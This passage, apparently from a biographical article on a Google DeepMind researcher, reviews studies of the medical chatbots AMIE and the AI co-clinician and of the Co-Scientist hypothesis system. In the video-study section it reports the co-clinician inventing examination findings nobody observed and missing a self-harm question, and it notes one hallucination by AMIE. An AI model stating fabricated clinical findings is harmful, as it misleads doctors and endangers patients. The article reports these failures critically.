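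*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which Natarajan co-authored, extended AMIE from diagnosis to care over several visits, in which a doctor has to judge whether a drug is working and what to try next. The system uses two agents, which are separately prompted models. One talks to the patient and responds quickly, while the other takes longer and plans treatment using clinical guidelines. Across 100 simulated cases, specialists found AMIE's management non-inferior to that of 21 primary care physicians, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin set for the comparison. AMIE's plans were more precise and followed the guidelines more closely. The cases were designed around British guidelines, which would favour a system that could consult them at length. The paper states that the results "do not suggest that AMIE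 is ready for clinical care".

### Real patients in Boston

AMIE was first used with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in October 2026, under the title *Conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence in ambulatory primary care*. Their co-authors include Natarajan and Adam Rodman, a physician at the hospital who has become one of the team's main clinical collaborators.

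The patients were English-speaking adults who had booked an urgent primary care appointment for a single complaint. Up to five days beforehand, they described the problem to AMIE by text chat. A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if there was a risk of the patient harming themselves or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, or potential clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The patient's doctor then received a transcript and a summary.

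Between April and November 2025, 114 patients enrolled and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They noted one hallucination, a statement AMIE had made up, and added clinical information in five conversations. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reported corrections or additions to "as many as six" chats. No stops in about a hundred conversations is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would mean many stops in a large health system.

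Clinical evaluators rated the conversations favourably in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the criterion, and patients did so in 48% to 96%. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed more positive after they had seen the doctor. Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and had read the transcript before 44 of those 60. They found it helpful for preparing in 33 of the 44 and thought it might have changed what they did in 25.

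*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), a preliminary report from March, compared AMIE's diagnoses with the final diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later. AMIE's first choice was right in 56% of cases, and its list included the right answer in 90%. The doctors had been offered AMIE's transcript and summary before they made their own diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the answer it was scored against. However, its accuracy remained high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, which is unsurprising, since AMIE could not examine patients or see their medical records.

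The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats improved care or saved time. Its participants were also younger than is typical of the clinic, where people over 60 made more than half of urgent visits. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. As a feasibility study, it established that AMIE could take histories from real patients under close supervision without obvious serious problems.

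### The AI co-clinician

On 30 April 2026 Natarajan, Karthikesalingam and Pushmeet Kohli, who heads DeepMind's science research, announced a successor programme in Google DeepMind's *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*. They proposed "triadic care", in which an AI agent helps patients between and during visits while their doctor keeps authority over decisions. One reason was a projected worldwide shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030.

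The programme has a version for doctors, which answers clinical questions and checks its citations. The team checked its answers to 98 realistic primary care questions for wrong or missing information and found a critical error in one. In blind comparisons, physicians preferred its answers to those of GPT-5.4 with search by 63 to 30, with five ties, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*. On multiple-choice questions about medicines, the two scored 73.3% and 72.7%. Primary care doctors had scored 61.3% with reference books.

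The version for patients works by live video. A patient won't wait half a minute for each reply, but a careful diagnosis may take that long. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, addressed this problem with two agents. The Talker watches, listens and replies at once. The Planner follows the conversation in the background, keeps track of possible diagnoses and tells the Talker what to ask or examine next. Natarajan, Karthikesalingam, Rodman and Ryutaro Tanno jointly led the work.

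The team wrote 20 scenarios in which sights and sounds mattered, and had ten resident physicians play the patients. They compared the AI co-clinician with three experienced primary care physicians, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and a version of the co-clinician without the Planner. The three physicians together handled 30 of the 120 visits, as did each AI system. The resident who had played the patient then scored the visit against a checklist for that case.

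| Score on the case checklist (%) | Physicians | AI co-clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (deciding how urgently the patient needs care) | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Communication and counselling | 91.7 | 75.0 |
| Treatment steps | 88.3 | 69.2 |
| Red flags (signs of a dangerous condition) | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Physical examination | 73.2 | 51.5 |

The checklists covered seven areas in each of 20 scenarios, for a total of 140 comparisons. The physicians were ahead in 72, the AI co-clinician was ahead in 19, and they tied in 49. DeepMind announced that the system matched or exceeded physicians in 68 of 140 areas, which is correct but combines the 49 ties with only 19 wins. The AI co-clinician was ahead of GPT-Realtime in 100 comparisons and behind in 8, and it did better than the version without a Planner in every area.

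It did some things that AMIE could not have done in a text chat. It noticed that a patient was using an inhaler wrongly and taught the right technique, and it guided another through a shoulder test that revealed an injured tendon. But it also told a patient to "follow my finger", which was impossible, and did not properly ask a depressed patient about self-harm. It sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, such as sounds that can only be heard with a stethoscope. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion", meaning that the model fills in what a patient with the suspected disease would probably have. A doctor who reads only the summary would have trouble catching such an error, because the invented finding fits the diagnosis.

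The results also cast some doubt on the earlier AMIE trials. The AI co-clinician came fairly close to the physicians on general rating scales, such as how sensible the differential diagnosis was, but the case checklists showed that it had missed red flags. Shah and colleagues point out that the general scales were developed for human trainees, in whom fluency and competence tend to go together. The main AMIE trial relied largely on such scales, so its 30 wins out of 32 probably overstate how well AMIE would have handled the dangerous details of each case.

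### A second video study

Four months later another Google team reported much better results in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They added a third agent, which watches longer stretches of video and keeps a list of what it has seen and heard. If a patient coughs in the first minute, the system can still take account of it in the eighth. They also stopped the agents from waiting for one another, which cut the average reply delay from 21.4 seconds to 2.6. Mike Schaekermann and Anil Palepu, both longstanding members of the AMIE team, led the study. Natarajan was not an author.

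Ten primary care physicians and the video version of AMIE each saw patient-actors in 100 scenarios, and 20 other physicians evaluated the consultations. AMIE scored 83% on the case checklists and the physicians 68%. Its first diagnosis was right in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians. The patient-actors favored the physicians for rapport, but the difference was not statistically significant.

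Better AI explains only part of the reversal. In the spring study, the physicians scored 73% on physical examination and the AI co-clinician 51%. In August, the physicians scored 47% on perception and examination and AMIE 74%. The two studies used different cases and checklists, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the physicians' performance seems to have fallen about as much as the AI's improved. The spring physicians worked at two academic medical centres. Those in August often just asked questions instead of guiding patients through an examination, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. They also had to keep their cameras off so that patients saw no face in either group.

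AMIE's ability to recognise visual signs was still uneven. In automated tests on short clips, it scored 24% on recognising tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. The trial left out cases that depended on signs the actors could not imitate, such as nystagmus or a rash.

### Augmenting doctors

In a 2026 talk, Natarajan said that "the story is still about augmentation" and argued that medicine was moving from a pair of doctor and patient to a group of three, with AI as a teammate. DeepMind's announcement likewise described such systems as supportive tools, not replacements for clinical judgement.

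Meredith Whittaker's fear that health systems would use such models to provide less care applies more strongly to a system that can hold the consultation itself. Natarajan can promise that AMIE is designed to assist doctors, but hospitals and insurers will decide how many doctors to employ. AMIE alone outperformed clinicians using AMIE on the 302 difficult cases, and administrators could cite that result to question whether the clinician is needed.

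The video work suggests an answer, since someone has to notice the findings the system invented and the question about self-harm it failed to ask. But in the Boston study a physician watched every chat from beginning to end, which is reasonable in a first study but would not relieve a shortage of doctors. Triadic care can do that only if doctors can supervise many conversations at once and still catch the few that go wrong. Neither the Boston study nor the simulations tested whether they can.

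Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam said larger studies with controlled comparisons would follow. Google has planned a randomised study with Included Health, an American company that provides medical care online.

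## The AI co-scientist and his position in 2026

The AI co-scientist is a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank scientific hypotheses. Google announced it in February 2025 and has called it Co-Scientist since 2026. The idea came from Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University. After Natarajan and Tao Tu spoke there about Med-PaLM in 2023, Peltz asked them whether such a model could generate hypotheses as well as answer questions. He was thinking of the causes of rare diseases.

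Most of the team thought it was too early, according to Air Street Press. Language models still made things up, and a hypothesis, unlike an exam question, has no answer key. A laboratory can lose months of work to a bad one. Natarajan and a small group went ahead anyway, which he compared to jumping off a cliff and building an aeroplane on the way down.

Juraj Gottweis, who worked in Google Cloud's AI research group, is the first author of both main papers on the system. Natarajan is the last author of both and one of the corresponding authors. The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) came first, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the *Nature* paper, lists five project leaders: Gottweis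 and Natarajan first, then Karthikesalingam, Annalisa Pawlosky and Yunhan Xu.

### How the system works

Natarajan complained that chatbots, when used as scientists, answer too quickly. He wanted a system that would work on one problem for hours or days, and he took the method from DeepMind's game-playing programs. AlphaGo had improved through self-play, and AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, had improved through tournaments. The AI co-scientist similarly makes hypotheses compete with one another.

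1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and can attach papers, constraints or ideas. A Supervisor agent divides the goal into tasks for the other agents, which work in parallel.
2. The Generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, some of them through simulated debates between scientists.
3. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It searches the web to see whether an idea is new and consistent with what is known. It may also go through the proposed experiment step by step, looking for the point where it would fail.
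4. The Proximity agent maps which hypotheses resemble each other, and the Ranking agent uses the map to arrange matches. Two highly ranked hypotheses get a debate over several turns, while weaker ones get a single quick comparison.
5. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or correcting the best ones, or by deliberately moving away from them. It never overwrites an old hypothesis, so a botched improvement has to win its own matches and can't drag down a good idea.
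6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and passes them on to the other agents. Suppose the goal is a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and nine reviews in ten notice that a candidate can't pass from the blood into the brain. The Meta-review agent tells the reviewer to check this every time. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

The agents all run on Gemini, and this process does not retrain it. They improve within a run only because their later prompts include summaries of earlier debates. Researchers call this scaling test-time compute, which means using more computation to answer a question rather than to train the model.

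The ranking uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to compare players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the ratings R imply an expected score for A:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

where the actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose a new hypothesis at 1,200 meets one at 1,400, and K is 32, a common value in chess. The newcomer's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and moves to 1,224, while its opponent drops to 1,376. If it loses, it gives up only about 8 points, because the ratings had already predicted the loss.

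Elo ratings are based on the assumption that contestants can be placed on a single scale from weak to strong, which may not be true of hypotheses. Hypothesis A could beat B because it is more original, B could beat C because it is easier to test, and C could beat A because it is more plausible. Gottweis and colleagues accept that the method has limitations but consider it a good guide to relative rank.

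### What the ratings measure

Gottweis and colleagues examined runs on 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, and divided the hypotheses from each run into ten batches by when they were created. Later batches had higher Elo ratings, and ratings were still rising at the end. On 15 harder goals written by seven biomedical experts, the system's hypotheses eventually overtook those of other leading models and the experts' own best guesses.

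However, Gemini judged all of these comparisons. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, objects that such tournaments "reduce to one model grading another". A rising rating shows that later hypotheses win more often when Gemini judges them. They may also be better science, but if Gemini tends to favor elaborate mechanisms, the Evolution agent will learn from the winners to propose them.

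In the *Nature* paper, the team tested the Reflection agent on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The probability that the agent gave a right answer a better review than a wrong one was 0.643 without web search and 0.651 with it. Guessing would score 0.5, so the agent was only a weak filter for wrong answers. Search helped far more with judging novelty. When the team gave the agent ideas that other scientists had already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

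The team also asked the experts who had written 11 of the 15 goals to rank the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. The other three averaged about 2.55, and random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so with only 11 goals this is hardly any preference. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest scores of the four for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

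These tests used models from around the beginning of 2025, and Gemini has improved a great deal since. Better models should make better judges, and they may also make an elaborate arrangement of agents less necessary. Gottweis and colleagues noted that two rival reasoning models were already competitive while using much less computation. The case for the system therefore depends mainly on the results scientists got when they tested its ideas in the laboratory.

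### Bacteria and borrowed tails

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study how genes move between bacteria, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Viruses called phages often carry the genes. A phage holds its DNA in a shell called a capsid and attaches to a bacterium with its tail. A given tail fits only some kinds of bacteria.

Penadés and Costa studied cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), stretches of bacterial DNA that make their own capsids but must take their tails from phages. They wanted to know how cf-PICIs had spread across bacterial species, even though a tail should restrict them to the bacteria it fits. Their experiments showed that the capsids can join with tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria.

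Penadés and his colleagues had not yet published their finding when Google approached them about a trial. They gave the system a question they had been pondering for over ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top-ranked one matched theirs. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Natarajan assured him that it didn't. Penadés told the BBC that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that his group was now working on one it had never considered. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés and colleagues, 2025), published in *Cell*, assesses all five.

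The Live Science article *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* was typical of the coverage. The comparison in its title is unfair to the researchers, who spent part of those 10 years producing findings that the system could read, and who also did the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true.

New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reported a more serious objection. Along with the question, the system received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team about how these elements take phage tails to spread. When the paper was published, the team believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the answer quickly because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had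 held the researchers back.

Penadés replied that the pieces were all in print but in different places, and that the system had put them together. This is a reasonable defence of the system's usefulness, since much good science combines known facts, and the people who wrote the 2023 paper hadn't immediately seen where it led. But the system had a large hint, because someone who knew the answer chose the question and the reading. A scientist who is still stuck doesn't know which paper to attach. Because one success doesn't show how often the system fails, it would be more informative to try it on several dozen questions with unpublished answers and count the failures.

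### Leukaemia and liver fibrosis

The other two cases involved new experiments. Doctors at Houston Methodist Hospital used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts reviewed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and picked five to test on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and three inhibited the cells.

One of the three was binimetinib, a drug for melanoma. According to the preprint, it halved the survival of one line of AML cells at 7 nanomolar, well within the range that patients can take. Doctors had already given binimetinib to people with AML in a phase II trial published in 2019, which the *Nature* paper cites. The team also asked for candidates without earlier evidence in AML, and one of these, KIRA6, worked at nanomolar concentrations too. KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that no regulator has approved for any disease,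 so it fits the term "repurposing" only loosely.

The *Nature* paper also reports synergistic drug combinations, which did more together than their separate effects would predict. According to the paper, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. That is impressive for a system whose reports can run to hundreds of pages, according to a 2025 feature in *Nature*.

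The success rate of three out of five is hard to judge because there is nothing to compare it with. Many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, and the study did not test five drugs that the same experts had chosen without the system. The experts' selection from the list of 30 may also explain much of the success. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on the limits of such evidence, concludes only that the system produced candidates that "received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". Natarajan and his co-authors also said that the drugs would need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

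Peltz tried out his own suggestion on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver, which has few treatments. His laboratory grows organoids, tiny models of the liver made from human cells. The system proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active without altering the DNA. Experts chose three of its 15 top-ranked proposals to test with existing drugs. Two of these reduced fibrosis in the organoids without poisoning the cells.

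The most promising drug was vorinostat, which the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for a cancer. TGF-beta, a signalling protein that drives scarring, damages chromatin, the material that packages DNA. In the organoids, vorinostat reduced this damage by more than 91%, though that figure does not measure the reduction in scarring. There were also signs that liver cells were regenerating.

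Natarajan presents vorinostat as a connection that a liver specialist might never have made. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics disagreed, telling New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs the system identified were already well known to act against fibrosis. If he is right, the system was good at finding a neglected lead, which is still useful to a laboratory that can test only three drugs. Neither study involved animals or patients, and most drugs that look promising in cells fail later.

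### Where it works, and for whom

Natarajan said in his 2026 talk that the successes had so far been in biology, where useful findings go unread in an enormous literature. He considered chemistry harder, and mathematics and physics harder still, because they depend more on following one long line of reasoning than on reading widely.

This is a fair description of Co-Scientist but no longer of AI in general, because other AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Turing Post (2026) recommends Co-Scientist for biology and drug discovery, and separate systems such as AxiomProver and AI Co-Mathematician for mathematical research. Natarajan's explanation leaves out that a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a system working on mathematics can find out whether it has succeeded without waiting for someone to grow cells in a lab, as testing Co-Scientist's hypotheses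 requires.

It also has competition in biology. On the same day, *Nature* published a paper on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin analyses experimental results as well as proposing hypotheses, and it suggested a new drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Individual researchers can apply to use Co-Scientist through an experimental Google tool called Hypothesis Generation. Google DeepMind opened registration in May 2026 and said access would roll out over the following weeks. A version for organisations was then in preview with the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories, among others. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* now documents this version for business customers. Because the system might suggest dangerous experiments, Google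 commissioned independent tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and added filters that flag unethical research goals.

### His position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, Google Research still lists Natarajan as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Air Street Press billed him as a "Research Lead" at the 2026 RAAIS conference on applied AI, which its parent firm organises. DeepMind's leadership changed in August 2026, but there is no public sign that his post changed with it.

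Many of the same people work on AMIE and the AI co-scientist. Tu, Anil Palepu, Ryutaro Tanno and Khaled Saab, for example, have co-written papers on both. Natarajan and Gottweis also recently co-wrote a paper on CoDaS, an "AI co-data-scientist" that looks for signs of disease in data from wearable sensors.

His RAAIS talk covered both halves of this work. He had last spoken there a couple of years earlier, about Med-PaLM. His next executive education course at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, "Innovation with AI in Healthcare", runs online from 7 to 15 December 2026 and is for people who manage health organisations.
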